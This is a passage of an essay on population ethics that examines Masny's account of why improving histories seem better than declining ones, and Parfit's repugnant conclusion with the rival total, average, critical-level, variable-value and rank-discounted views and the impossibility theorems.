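Masny concludes that the original intuition was too strong. He now wants to explain why Improvement is *typically* better than Decline. He compares this to the study of death, where philosophers may begin by assuming that death is always bad for the person who dies, then notice that it can spare someone great pain, and finally try to explain why death is bad in the cases where it is.

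### Levelling down the past

Pattern views face a further objection, which Masny adapts from the levelling down objection to egalitarianism. Some egalitarians think equality in itself makes an outcome better. Their critics point out that one way to achieve equality is to make the better-off worse off until they are level with everyone else. This benefits nobody, yet these egalitarians must say it improves the outcome in one respect.

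The same thing can happen across time. The rule that subtracts half of every drop takes 3 points from the falling history. If the first generation had been worse off, so that the history ran 5, 5, 2, the rule would subtract only 1.5. Nobody would be better off, but the history would be better in one respect because its earliest people had worse lives.

Lowering starting welfare from 8 to 5 makes the history worse overall, since its score falls from 12 to 10.5. But with a penalty of more than 1 point per unit of decline, the same change would make the history better, just as too large a bonus for improvement would reward a miserable childhood. At 1.5 points per unit, the history 8, 5, 2 scores 6, while the history 5, 5, 2 scores 7.5.

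Keeping the penalty below 1 avoids that result but doesn't answer the objection, for much the same reason that Fletcher's examples remain a problem for a small bonus in a single life. It still seems wrong that the worse lives of the first generation count in favour of the history at all. The objection is even more pressing for histories than for single lives, because a person might accept an unhappy youth for the sake of a life with a better shape, but the first generation gets nothing in return.

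### Lessons learned from other people's suffering

Velleman's explanation, that later events can change the meaning of earlier ones, does better in these tests. Applied to history, it would give value to learning from earlier generations' mistakes or making their efforts succeed. Such relations are probably more common when things are improving. But neither mayfly history has any, and the two food histories have the same number, so on his account the two histories in each pair are equally good, as Masny thinks they should be.

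Masny argues that it misses other cases. In *Found Equality*, people are very unequal at first, but they happen to discover new resources that mostly benefit the worst-off, and each generation is more equal than the last. In *Lost Equality*, people begin as equals but neglect their equal relations, which gradually break down. The changes are so slow that nobody notices them, or at least nobody is affected by noticing. Nobody in either history learns from past mistakes or completes the work of an earlier generation. Masny still thinks Found Equality is better, and finds something tragic in failing to maintain an equality that people already had.

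A narrative theorist could add "failing to maintain things" to the list of relations that matter. But the list would then need a principle for deciding what belongs on it, because many relations between events have no value. A delicious salad today doesn't redeem yesterday's stubbed toe. Kauppinen's version provides such a principle by tying narrative value to the pursuit of worthwhile goals, but it can't explain Found Equality, where people become equal by luck rather than by trying. Masny thinks the narrative account must either leave such cases unexplained or become a miscellaneous list.

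The two histories differ in the cause of the change as well as its direction. Equality rises through luck in one and falls through neglect in the other, so someone who prefers Found Equality may be objecting to the neglect and not to the direction. Masny would agree, since he goes on to develop this explanation. The example therefore gives no support to the idea that direction itself matters.

His deepest objection to the narrative account concerns redemption. Velleman thinks that learning from a personal tragedy can do more than offset it. That may be true when the person who learns is the person who suffered. But people today have also learned a good deal from centuries of racial and sexual discrimination, both about what it is like to live under oppression and about the power of collective action. It would be grotesque to say that these lessons cancel the victims' suffering. Katkov's point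 about separate beings applies here.

The objection doesn't rule out the weaker claim that it might be better for later generations to learn something from an atrocity than to learn nothing, even though the atrocity remains exactly as bad for its victims. Narrative relations would then have some value, but that still wouldn't explain why Found Equality seems better than Lost Equality.

### Conservation as the missing value

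Masny's own account begins with a view called conservatism about value, which G. A. Cohen defended. On this view, we have a moral reason to preserve certain valuable things even when we could replace them with something better. For example, we have a reason to keep the Golden Gate Bridge even if engineers could build a more impressive bridge in its place, though we have no reason to keep a particular ten-dollar bill if another is available. Masny thinks we have the same kind of reason to preserve languages, traditions, shared projects and relations of equality as we do to preserve the bridge.

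The reason applies to everyone, including people who will never see the bridge, but other considerations can outweigh it. It also depends on the kind of thing at stake. A firework display is valuable but isn't meant to last, the dust on a Picasso doesn't need preserving, and a language would probably die if it were kept from changing.

So far this is a claim about what people ought to do, while the puzzle is about which history is better. To connect the two, Masny borrows an idea from Temkin and Parfit, who discuss the possibility that deceiving people or treating them unjustly makes the world worse, apart from any further harm it causes. Masny extends this to the neglect or destruction of valuable parts of a culture. If he is right, letting the bridge fall is wrong and also makes the history in which it happens worse.

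The last step is the observation that societies in decline tend to neglect or destroy more of what they inherited than improving societies do. Since such failures are bad in themselves, Improvement is typically better than Decline.

Masny gives no formula, but a simple one makes the structure easier to see. Let E stand for the value of equality in each period, and let F stand for the value of whatever the people of that period inherited and failed to keep up. He suggests that the badness of a failure is proportional to the value of what people lose, so a single constant c will do:

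V = (W₁ + W₂ + W₃) + (E₁ + E₂ + E₃) − c(F₂ + F₃)

Suppose equality is worth 0, 1 and 2 in the successive periods of Found Equality, and 2, 1 and 0 in Lost Equality. Each history then contains 3 units of equality. If welfare is the same too, adding equality to the sum doesn't break the tie. But the second and third generations in Lost Equality each fail to preserve one unit, so their history scores 2c lower.

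The last term resembles the penalty for drops in welfare, but it applies only to things worth conserving, and only to losses that people had some power to prevent. When nobody fails to conserve anything, as in the mayfly world, the term is zero, so the rising and falling histories tie, as they do on the total view.

On Masny's account, a declining history can even be better than a rising one. He describes a rising history in which people are slightly careless with their culture but get much happier through good luck, and a falling one in which they conserve everything with great care but become less happy through bad luck. His account implies that the falling history is better. He admits that this may be surprising but thinks it is correct, and it follows if the direction of a history is not what matters.

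Masny counts failures to conserve as bad but does not count successes as good. If successes were good, people would have a reason to create valuable things just to preserve them later, which would be like making a promise just for the pleasure of keeping it. The asymmetry has a drawback. A society that never achieves equality has none to lose, so in one respect its history is better than Lost Equality. Masny can reply that Lost Equality contained some equality for a time, which counts separately in its favour. Most people think about broken promises in roughly this way, and the drawback doesn't seem serious.

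### Revolutions, plateaus and bad luck

Masny argues that his account doesn't condemn the Industrial Revolution for sweeping away many old ways of life, because much of what disappeared, such as feudalism and mass illiteracy, wasn't worth keeping. Extreme poverty also fell from about 84 percent of the world's population in 1820 to less than 10 percent two centuries later, and he thinks this alone outweighs the losses. The account still leaves room for some regret about the languages and landscapes that industrialisation destroyed, and a theory that left none would seem less plausible.

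A harder case is *Plateau*, in which humanity's fortunes start mixed and stay that way. In the running example this would be 5, 5, 5, again totaling 15. Improvement also seems better than Plateau, but nobody in Plateau appears to have lost anything.

Masny's answer draws on Samuel Scheffler's work on immigration and culture. Scheffler argues that a culture stays alive only if people keep reinterpreting and changing it. Conserving the practice of making art therefore means letting people try new forms, not storing more copies of old paintings. Similarly, malaria kills over half a million people a year, and people can conserve the campaign against it only by letting the campaign develop, which will usually save lives. If a society doesn't improve over many generations, it has probably failed to look after some of its valuable projects.

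On this view, a plateau is evidence of something bad but is not bad itself. Suppose the people of Plateau kept up every practice and fought malaria as hard as they could, but the science happened to be too difficult. Masny would have to say that their history is no worse than Improvement, apart from any difference in the goods the two histories contain. He accepts that the two are sometimes equal, and the mayfly world makes this verdict easier to believe. But the verdict is close to the total view's defence of its own position, that we care about progress because of what usually goes with it.

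Declines caused by bad luck raise a similar difficulty. According to the history Masny uses, Polynesian settlers reached Easter Island around 800, and their society flourished until about 1200 and then declined. The island had few resources, and its nearest neighbours were 1,300 and 2,300 miles away. If the society was doomed from the start, its decline still seems tragic, even though nobody failed to conserve anything.

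Masny follows Jared Diamond in attributing the decline partly to the islanders and partly to conditions on the island. Rival groups competed to put up nearly a thousand stone statues, some weighing 75 tons, and used up timber and labour they needed for other things. Many archaeologists now dispute Diamond's story of self-inflicted collapse, so the example is shaky. Even if Diamond is right, it shows only that real declines often involve some negligence.

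Masny says that we shouldn't think a decline caused entirely by bad luck is worse than the corresponding improvement. On his view, a volcano can still do terrible harm by leaving the people who live after the eruption badly off and destroying their libraries and temples, but the same periods in reverse would be equally bad overall. Readers who disagree can still accept a weaker version of his view, on which neglect is one of the things that make decline worse.

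### When everyone is better off in the declining history

*Decline+* is the most serious challenge. The same people exist in Improvement and Decline+, again at different times, but each is better off in Decline+. Suppose each generation gains half a unit. Improvement runs 2, 5, 8, for a total of 15, while Decline+ runs 8.5, 5.5, 2.5, for a total of 16.5. Masny's account implies that Decline+ is worse overall if its additional failures of conservation count for more than 1.5 units.

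It is uncomfortable to tell every person who will ever live that the better history is the one in which they are worse off. Pattern views also have this problem. If we subtract half of every drop in welfare from the total, Improvement scores 15 and Decline+ scores 13.5, so Improvement ranks higher even though everyone is worse off in it.

Masny replies that this shouldn't shock anyone who accepts values other than welfare. If equality or knowledge matters in itself, it can sometimes outweigh a gain in welfare, even a gain that everyone shares. He also distinguishes the case from levelling down. Making early people worse off is enough to produce the relevant kind of improvement on a pattern view, but it doesn't conserve anything on his.

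The distinction is sound, and it gives Masny an advantage over Kamm, but it answers only one of two complaints. The levelling-down complaint is that nothing has become better in any respect. Decline+ prompts the different complaint that conservation, even if it has some value, shouldn't outweigh the interests of everyone. Masny says that a large gain in welfare should outweigh a small loss of conservation, and that a large loss of conservation should outweigh a small gain in welfare, but he doesn't say how much welfare a given amount of conservation is worth. Someone could accept his account and make c so small that it only breaks ties. That would avoid most of the trouble and still rank Found Equality above Lost Equality.

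Masny closes with a practical case in which humanity discovers *Compound X*, a finite, irreplaceable resource that can greatly raise living standards everywhere. People could use most of it now, so that living standards rise quickly and then decline as it runs out. Or they could save most of it and phase it in slowly, aiming for steady improvement until the end. Masny says that if the shape of history didn't matter, either plan would be fine, other things being equal. On his account, people should save most of it. He treats Compound X as a metaphor for fossil fuels, fertile soil, fresh water and a moderate climate. He argues that we should leave later generations enough to sustain and develop what is valuable in their culture, which is more than they need for lives worth living.

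The conclusion is attractive, but the argument doesn't quite support it. The account supports leaving each generation enough to look after its inheritance, which an even allocation might do as well as a rising one. The total view may also favor some allocations over others in practice. If the compound does more good for poor people than for rich ones, the total will be larger when no generation uses most of it. If humanity might die out early, that is a reason to use some of it soon.

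### Unfinished business

Masny thinks cultural progress is valuable because of what people must do to keep a living culture going. In *Unfinished Business*, Knutzen (2023) values the development itself. He starts from Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because the story involves long-term endeavours that people haven't finished. Bennett regarded this as a personal preference, and Knutzen tries to turn it into a reason others might share.

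The usual explanation of why extinction would be bad is that it would prevent the welfare future people would have enjoyed. This assumes that adding happy people makes the world better, which many philosophers deny. Knutzen thinks extinction would be bad partly because it would prevent further valuable developments in culture. His explanation doesn't need that assumption, though he is inclined to accept it and thinks the two explanations could be combined. Human beings have existed for about 300,000 years but farmed for only 12,000, and most of the great scientific discoveries are very recent, so it would be strange if people had already exhausted what they could discover or create.

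Some important tasks are not unfinished business in the sense that gives humanity a reason to continue. Feeding everyone is more urgent than launching another space probe, but Knutzen thinks the need to feed everyone is a reason to treat people well *if* they exist, not a reason for more people to exist. Finding out whether intelligent life exists elsewhere might be a reason to keep going. On the total view, both tasks count according to the welfare they produce.

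Knutzen contrasts his view with Scheffler's, on which extinction would be bad because it would destroy what people already value. He argues that this explanation gives no reason to prefer a culture that develops over one that stays the same forever. Masny answers in a footnote that this is strictly correct but misleading, because looking after a culture almost always improves it. They disagree most sharply about the version of Plateau in which people take excellent care of everything but discover nothing new. Masny sees no failure there, but on Knutzen's view something valuable is missing.

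Knutzen wrote about extinction, but his view also has implications for histories with equal totals. If a falling history begins at its cultural peak, it contains no development, while a rising one may contain a great deal. The rising history would then be better, even if people in the falling one lost their culture through bad luck. In the mayfly world nobody can build on earlier work, so the histories are equally good on both his view and Masny's. Neither view supports Brentano's principle in its general form, since an increase in pleasure alone would be neither conservation nor cultural development.

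Knutzen thinks this development would be valuable because it would make human history more "collectively meaningful", roughly as achievements make a person's life more meaningful. In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny (2025) argues that if collective meaning really is analogous to individual meaning, then our meaning-based reasons to prevent extinction are substantially different from the ones Knutzen describes. This doesn't show that cultural development has no value of its own, but it is another example of how much can go wrong when a theory about individual lives is applied to history.

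O'Brien's *Mirrored Histories Case* resembles Masny's puzzle, but O'Brien uses it to examine whether conservatives should care only about valuable things that exist at present or also about those that exist at other times. A woman wakes up without her memory and doesn't know which of two histories she is in. In one, a valuable object existed in the past and is gone. In the other, it exists now and will continue to exist. The object lasts equally long in both. O'Brien asks whether she has a reason to hope for one history over the other.

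Unlike Masny's god, the woman has a place in time. If she hopes that the object still exists, she may want it to be part of her own world. Her preference wouldn't show that a history is better when its treasures come late. On Masny's account, it also matters why the object disappeared in the first history. A history is worse if people tore down a temple, but it is not worse than its mirror image if an earthquake destroyed the temple.

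### The reply from the total view

A defender of the total view can explain in several ways why Improvement seems better. The most obvious is that decline has bad effects in real life. People who let equality decline through neglect will probably neglect other things too, and their descendants will suffer for it. Masny stipulates that these effects are absent, but people don't lose a useful habit of mind just because they are told to set it aside. The preference disappears in the mayfly world, where such effects are impossible, which fits this explanation well.

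Sympathy may also influence people's preferences between the two histories. Decline ends with the people whose welfare is 2, so the reader finishes the story thinking about them, whereas Improvement begins with them and ends with people who are flourishing. Describing both histories backwards, from the final generation to the first, would test this explanation. If people's preferences weakened or reversed, the order of the telling would be partly responsible for the original preferences. Masny's appeal to distant civilisations doesn't rule this out, since it is natural to imagine a distant civilisation from the perspective of someone inside it looking forward in time.

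Feldman suspects that people confuse the beauty of a life that gets better over time with its value to the person living it. Someone who thinks that only welfare matters can extend this suspicion to histories. It is less effective there against pluralists, who can say that beauty is one of the things that make a world better.

Raibley mentions another atomist reply, that people are responding to some good the example left out. For histories this is the most interesting reply, because Masny partly agrees with it. He thinks people are responding to a failure to conserve goods such as equality, art and knowledge, and that the badness of neglecting them makes one history worse than the other. Adding the goods themselves to the sum wouldn't explain the preference, since each can be present for just as long in both histories.

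Here the total view and Masny's account do conflict. On the total view, neglect is bad only when it makes someone's life go worse. If the Golden Gate Bridge collapsed, a better one replaced it and nobody minded, the total view implies that the only bad thing would be the cost of the work. Many people will find that hard to accept. Others will suspect that they can't really imagine a case in which nobody minds, and that their reluctance to lose the bridge reflects the pleasure and attachment it inspires in actual people.

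That dispute is about whether anything besides welfare matters and has little to do with the order of good and bad periods. If the figures 2, 5, 8 and 8, 5, 2 describe only welfare, and no generation has neglected anything of value, Masny also ranks the two histories equally.

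## The repugnant conclusion and the theories built to avoid it

Masny's paired histories contain the same people in a different order. The total view faces its best-known objection when two histories also differ in how many people they contain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, Sidgwick came close to noticing this objection when he wrote that utilitarians should want a population to grow until total rather than average happiness reaches its maximum.

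Derek Parfit made the objection famous. *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 2004, first published in 1986) describes an outcome A in which ten billion people all have excellent lives. In outcome Z, a far larger population has lives barely worth living. Nothing bad ever happens to these people, but the only good things they have are "muzak and potatoes".

Suppose each life in A has a lifetime welfare of 100, and Z contains two trillion people at 1. Total welfare is 1 trillion in A and 2 trillion in Z, so the total view ranks Z higher. Making the lives in A better only means that Z must be larger to have the greater total. If everyone in A were at 1,000, eleven trillion people in Z would be enough. Parfit compares Z to a vast heap of milk bottles that each contain one drop.

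Nobody could create Z with the Earth's resources, but Parfit doesn't think this helps the total view. He imagines someone who believes that only preventing suffering matters, which implies that painlessly destroying all life would be best. That person couldn't defend the view by pointing out that nobody can actually do this. Parfit also thinks Z is a fairer test than Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being who gets more happiness from any resource than everyone else would lose by giving it up, because we can imagine a drab life and then a great many of them, but not a life millions of times better than our own.

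### Mere addition

Rejecting the total view does not remove the problem, because Parfit has another argument that doesn't assume extra people make the world better. It compares A with three other outcomes. In A+, the ten billion people at 100 exist along with ten billion others at 50, who live across an ocean that nobody has crossed. In Divided B, the ocean is still there but both groups are at 80. In B, people have crossed the ocean, and there is one population of twenty billion at 80. The argument has three steps:

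1. A+ is not worse than A. The extra people have lives well worth living, their existence harms nobody, and the inequality is nobody's fault.
2. Divided B is better than A+. Each person in the worse-off group gains 30 and each person in the better-off group loses only 20, so there is more welfare and it is equally distributed.
3. B is exactly as good as Divided B, since crossing the ocean changes nobody's welfare.

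It follows that B is not worse than A. Yet most people believe it would be worse to have twice as many people, all worse off, so we have to give up at least one of these beliefs.

Defenders of the total view give up the belief that B is worse. Defenders of the average view, on which higher average welfare is better, reject the first step because the average falls from 100 to 75. Some egalitarians reject it too, because A+ contains inequality and A does not. Parfit replies that rejecting the first step means believing it would have been better if the worse-off group had never lived. He finds this especially hard to accept when both groups belong to one society and the worse-off group is worse off because its members are deaf. He also warns against rejecting the step merely because it conflicts with the other beliefs, since one could reject each of them for the same reason.

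Rejecting the second step seems to require believing that a loss of 20 to the best-off matters more than a gain of 30 to equally many people who are worse off. Parfit calls this view Elitism, and few people would defend it.

Someone might object that the argument is a trick, because the original ten billion fall from 100 to 80, so the new arrivals were bad for them. Parfit answers by supposing that the world was actually in state A+ in some past century and never changed. We can still ask whether it would have been better if the worse-off group had never existed, and whether a change to B would have been an improvement.

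### Rival ways of scoring a population

Most rivals to the total view replace its formula with another one. Write n for the number of people who ever live and a for their average lifetime welfare. Then

Total: V = n × a

Average: V = a

Critical level: V = n × (a − α)

Variable value: V = a × g(n)

On a critical-level view, a new life improves the world only if its welfare is above some positive threshold α. On a variable-value view, g(n) rises almost in proportion to population size n when n is small, but levels off as n grows.

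Rank-discounted views weight people according to how well off they are compared with everyone else. Greaves describes a version by Theodore Sider called Geometrism. It lists the people with positive welfare from best off to worst off and divides each person's welfare by a larger number than the last:

V = w₁ + w₂/r + w₃/r² + …

Here r is slightly above 1. People with negative welfare get a separate sum of the same kind that starts with the worst off.

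The worked comparison uses α = 5, g(n) = n/(1 + n/100 billion), and r = 1 + 1/(100 billion). Scores are in billions, except on the average view.

| View | A | A+ | B | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 1,500 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Average | 100 | 75 | 80 | 1 |
| Critical level | 950 | 1,400 | 1,500 | −8,000 |
| Variable value | 909 | 1,250 | 1,333 | 95 |
| Geometrism | 952 | 1,382 | 1,450 | 100 |

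All four rival theories rank A above Z. On the variable-value view and on Geometrism, a population at level 1, however large, can never score more than 100 billion. But only the average view ranks B below A. The other three give the same rankings as the total view throughout the mere addition argument, and differ from it when the population is much larger or the added lives are much poorer.

The average view has the most familiar costs. Start with ten people at 100. Adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than nothing, lowers the average to 90. Adding ten people at 50, whose lives are good, lowers it to 75. The average view therefore implies that it would be better to add the miserable person. Philosophers call this kind of result the sadistic conclusion. Parfit adds that, on the average view, it might be best if only the best-off nation had children, and he suggests the Norwegians.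 (Some economists add up the average welfare of each generation instead, which is a different rule with its own problems.)

Critical-level views also imply the sadistic conclusion. With a threshold of 5, adding twenty people at 4 subtracts 20 from the value of the world, while adding one person at −10 subtracts only 15. They also imply a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion, since ten trillion people at 5.1 score 1,000 billion and so beat A. Raising the threshold makes this easier to accept, because the people in the larger population then have fairly good lives. But it also makes the sadistic conclusion worse, since with a threshold of 30, adding fifty people at 29 is worse than adding one person at −10.

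In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) considers a gentler version on which lives between zero and the threshold are neither good nor bad for the world. On this view, nothing would be lost if people just below the threshold had lives barely worth living instead. Parfit calls this the Callous Conclusion.

Variable-value views behave like the average view once the population is large, so they also imply the sadistic conclusion. Parfit objects mainly to how they count suffering. If everyone is at −100, doubling the population from ten trillion to twenty trillion lowers the score in the example by only about half of one percent. But the ten trillion additional people suffer as much as the others, and it is very hard to believe their suffering makes almost no difference. Applying the limit only to good lives would avoid this problem, but Parfit doesn't think anyone could justify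 that restriction.

Geometrism never implies that adding a life worth living makes things worse, but it gives more weight to the welfare of the better-off. Take two people, Jim at 100 and Bob at 20, and let r be 1.1 to make the effect visible. Their score is 118.2. If both were at 61, there would be more total welfare and no inequality, but the score would fall to 116.5. Sider didn't believe the theory. He invented it to show that a variable-value view could avoid the repugnant conclusion without implying that mere additions make things worse.

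The economists Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber prefer to rank people from worst off to best off, giving the most weight to the worst off. This removes the favoritism but brings back the sadistic conclusion. With weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, two people at 10 score 19. Adding one person at −1 lowers the score to 16.1, while adding four people at 1 lowers it to 15.9, because each person added at the bottom reduces the weight given to everyone better off.

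A different approach begins with Jan Narveson's remark that we should make people happy but be neutral about making happy people. This is hard to turn into a theory. If neutrality means that adding someone leaves the world exactly as good as before, then adding a person at welfare level 5 and adding the same person at level 100 must be equally good, which is absurd. Some philosophers say that populations of different people are incomparable, but then a world of bliss would not be better than a world of torment with one extra inhabitant. Others count only the harm people suffer by being worse off than they could have been. If A and Z contain entirely different people, and nobody in either could have been better off, then nobody is harmed and the outcomes tie. This approach therefore does not support the judgment that A is better than Z, which was the reason for seeking an alternative to the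 total view.

### What the impossibility theorems prove

Parfit spent years hoping for a theory without any of these drawbacks, which he called Theory X. The impossibility theorems are a reason to think that nobody will find one.

A simple version of the argument uses numbers from Parfit's 2016 paper, where he calls it the Up Down Argument. In World A, N people are at welfare level 100. In World Alpha, N people are at 200, and a million times as many others are at 1. World Y has as many people as Alpha, all at 2. Alpha seems better than A, since the N people are twice as well off and everyone else has a life worth living. Y seems better than Alpha, since the total nearly doubles and everyone is equal. If both judgments are right, Y must be better than A. This is a version of the repugnant conclusion, because lives at level 2 are barely worth living if the unit of welfare is small enough.

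The argument for the repugnant conclusion needs only three principles. First, a change is an improvement if it makes everyone who already exists better off and adds people whose lives are worth living. Second, moving to perfect equality is an improvement if total welfare rises and the number of people stays the same. Third, "better than" is transitive, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C. No theory can satisfy all three principles and reject the repugnant conclusion.

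Yew-Kwang Ng published an informal proof of a result like this in 1989. In *Future Generations*, Arrhenius (2000) set out to prove similar results from weaker conditions, which are harder to reject. Four of his six theorems are about which outcomes are better. The other two are about what people ought to choose, and they matter because some philosophers suppose that only consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, need to worry about these puzzles.

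Many people are willing to reject mere addition and say that adding lives worth living can make the world worse. This isn't enough to escape some of Arrhenius's later theorems, which don't use any principle about such additions and instead rule out the sadistic conclusion. To escape those theorems, they would also have to accept the sadistic conclusion.

The theorems do not show which condition is false. Every one of them assumes that the repugnant conclusion, or something close to it, is unacceptable. Greaves points out that accepting it would therefore escape all of them at once, and that the total view satisfies every other condition. People who find that too high a price have questioned the logical assumptions instead. Some argue that welfare levels don't form the kind of scale the proofs need, or that many outcomes can't be precisely ranked. Larry Temkin thinks that how two outcomes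 compare can depend on which other outcomes are available. (Peter Eckersley has since used the theorems to question whether AI systems should have precise objectives at all.)

### A very long drab life

The conflict between quality and quantity also arises within a single life. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a rich human life with the life of an oyster-like creature that has hardly any consciousness and only slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the oyster's life would be better if it lasted long enough. McTaggart gave the human a million years. Kraut (2017), in *Oysters and Experience Machines*, makes the comparison easier to imagine by giving the human about ninety. If each human year contains 100 units of welfare and each oyster year contains 0.01, the oyster's total exceeds the human's after 900,000 years.

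Parfit's 1986 essay contains a similar choice between a Century of Ecstasy and a Drab Eternity of muzak and potatoes. If a year is worth 100 in the first life and 1 in the second, the drab life has the larger total after ten thousand years. Parfit would still choose the century, and thinks many other people would too. This choice involves no redistribution between people, and nobody's existence is in question, so it avoids several of the complications in the population case.

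Kraut considers four ways to resist McTaggart, including the following three. The oyster has no idea of itself as something that lasts, so perhaps it has a good now and another good later without ever having *more* good. Or its pleasure might stop being good for it after a time. Or each additional year might be worth less than the one before, so the total approaches a limit. If every year were worth 99.9 percent of the previous one, the oyster's life could never be worth more than 10, while ninety human years would still be worth about 8,600. This last proposal resembles the variable-value view and has a similar difficulty, because it would also limit how bad thousands of years of pain could be.

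Kraut prefers a fourth answer, which he finds in Plato and Aristotle. Some goods belong to a higher order than others, so enough of the higher good is better than any amount of the lower. He compares a student who writes a few A papers with one who writes any number of C papers. When a sceptic asks why a huge quantity of mild pleasure couldn't eventually add up to more, Kraut says no explanation is needed, because our experience of both kinds of good makes the judgment self-evident. This argument is too hasty, because the disagreement is about the total value of something like a hundred thousand years of a mildly pleasant taste, and people have experienced the taste but not that length of time.

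Parfit hoped to use the same idea against the population argument. In the series of outcomes leading down to Z, the best things in life gradually disappear, starting with Mozart's music, then Haydn's, then Venice, then Verona. Parfit suggests that losing one of these might make the world worse even if the change brings a great net benefit to the people it affects. He calls this view Perfectionism and admits that it sometimes seems crazy to him, but he prefers it to Elitism because it gives special importance to the best things rather than the best-off people. It also explains why Z seems less repugnant if everyone there gets to hear great music once.

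The obvious objection is that there is no sharp break between Mozart and muzak. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, someone else is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down. If enough of the next-best thing can always make up for a small loss of quality, then enough muzak can make up for the loss of Mozart.

Parfit's answer, by 2016, was that many of these comparisons are imprecise. Being a doctor might be neither better nor worse for you than being a fairly successful writer or a slightly more successful one, even though the second writing career is better than the first. So "not worse than" does not carry through a chain as "better than" does. Parfit claims that each small step down in quality of life, however many people it adds, leads to an outcome that is only imprecisely equal to the last. A long series of such steps can therefore lead to an outcome much worse than the first.

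This works fairly well against someone who simply asserts that each step is an improvement, but it is less convincing against someone who gives reasons for each step. Suppose N people are at 101 and a million times as many are at 95, and then everyone moves to 99. For each person who loses 2, a million people gain 4. Parfit must deny that this is an improvement. He concedes that the denial is not plausible in itself, but defends it by arguing that the repugnant conclusion is even less plausible.

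### Reasons to accept it

Other philosophers think we should accept the conclusion. Huemer (2008) offers four arguments for it in *In Defence of Repugnance* and contends that opponents rely on a bare intuition that several biases could have distorted. People have trouble grasping very large numbers, for example, and may underestimate the total value of many small amounts. They may picture themselves in the two populations and prefer the one where they would be better off. They may also imagine a life barely worth living as a bad life, when by definition it is a good one.

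These explanations have some force, but the point about large numbers is weaker than it seems. Parfit replies that we can understand the belief that *no* number of drab lives would be enough without picturing a trillion people. The worry about what "barely worth living" means is more serious. Parfit came to think that people like us with only muzak and potatoes might have lives worse than nothing, or might make their lives fairly good by composing poems in their heads. He suggested imagining much simpler creatures instead, which makes Z easier to define but harder to compare with any human life.

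*What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2021) is a joint statement by 29 philosophers, economists and other researchers. They agreed that a theory can be adequate even if it implies the repugnant conclusion, and that other properties of a theory may turn out to be decisive. They also agreed that we have no reason to doubt that ethics is coherent just because many plausible principles imply the conclusion. The statement does not endorse the conclusion or the total view. Some signatories think the conclusion is true, others think it is ill-defined, and others doubt that it would ever affect a real decision. The signatories report that Parfit, late in life, called it a mistake to reject strong arguments merely because their conclusions are implausible. That is in tension with his 2016 defence of imprecision, which relies heavily on how implausible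 the repugnant conclusion is.

Commenters on an online forum complained that the statement contained little new argument and amounted to an appeal to authority. Spears (2021), a signatory, replied that it takes a substantive position and that joint statements are common in other disciplines that study population. Both the complaint and the reply seem fair. The statement is good evidence that specialists no longer automatically reject a theory for implying the conclusion, but the case for accepting the conclusion has to be made separately.

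Budolfson and Spears (2022) make part of that case in *Does the Repugnant Conclusion Have Important Implications for Axiology*, where they argue that the rival theories do not really avoid the repugnant conclusion. The usual examples compare two complete populations. In practice, people can only add to a population that already exists, which changes the theories' verdicts.

Suppose a trillion people have already lived, all at −10. Adding the ten billion excellent lives of A would raise the overall average to −8.9. Adding the two trillion drab lives of Z would raise it to −2.7, so the average view implies that adding Z is better. The variable-value formula from the table gives the same ranking. Unlike the total view, the average view would favor adding two trillion people even if their lives were worth exactly zero, since they would still raise the average.

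Budolfson and Spears prove that this is quite general. The key condition is that as more and more people at one level of welfare join a population, the population becomes about as good as if everyone were at that level. Total, average, critical-level and variable-value views all meet this condition, and all imply some repugnant addition. Rank-discounted views don't meet it, because they can give a tiny group more weight than everyone else, but Budolfson and Spears argue that these views have equally repugnant implications. They also criticize theories that rank higher goods above any quantity of lower ones, which might favor giving one person another minute of opera over sparing everyone else lifelong intestinal pain. This example is a weaker objection to Parfit's version, because he claims only that a *sufficient* number of excellent lives outranks any number of drab ones.

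A defender of the average view could say that the example is repugnant because of the trillion miserable people, who aren't part of the original comparison. But the average view would still recommend drab lives over excellent ones for a reason that has nothing to do with the lives themselves. This removes much of the motivation for preferring the average view, though it doesn't show that the original conclusion is true.

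More direct support for the total view comes from attempts to derive it from general principles. One is separability across people, the principle that the value of adding someone should not depend on people the addition doesn't affect. It would be odd if the case for having a child today depended on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Separability excludes average, variable-value and rank-discounted views. It allows critical-level views, so Zuber and colleagues mention them as an option for people who find separability plausible but mere addition implausible.

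Other arguments use risk. Budolfson and Spears cite recent papers by Arrhenius and Orri Stefánsson, by Jacob Nebel and by Spears as pointing toward an additive theory. For example, suppose that in Z, each of two trillion possible people is certain to exist at level 1. A lottery instead gives each of them a 1 in 200 chance of existing at level 100, and those who lose never exist. If never existing counts as zero, the lottery is worth 0.5 to each person and Z is worth 1, so Z is the better prospect for everyone. But whoever wins, the lottery produces ten billion people at level 100, which is A. If an option that is better for everyone is better overall, and it doesn't matter who the winners are, Z is better than A.

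The argument neatly replaces a judgment about huge populations with one about what is good for a single person. One can resist it by denying that never existing is worth zero to anybody, or by holding that a small chance of a wonderful life is a better prospect than the certainty of a drab one. The second reply applies the preference for the Century of Ecstasy to chances instead of years.

### The same lives in a different order

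None of the formulas in this debate depends on when people live. They use the number of people, their average lifetime welfare, or their rank from best off to worst off. Suppose one person lives in each period, with lifetime welfares of 2, 5 and 8 in the rising history and 8, 5 and 2 in the falling one. The average is 5 in both. With r at 1.1, Geometrism gives both histories 8 + 5/1.1 + 2/1.21, or about 14.2, because it puts the 8 first regardless of when that person lived. Perfectionism also ranks the histories equally if both contain the same great music and the same cities.

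On the average view, the welfare of past people affects how future populations rank, but the order in which people live does not. Budolfson and Spears use the effect of past people to argue that average and total utilitarians should often agree about population growth, given that welfare has been improving. Suppose 100 billion people lived in the past at welfare level 10 and another 100 billion will live in the future at 50, for an average of 30. If there were 200 billion future people at 45 instead, the average would be 33.3. The larger future is better on the average view, even though everyone in it is worse off than the smaller group would have been. The averages would be the same if the people at 10 lived last instead of first.

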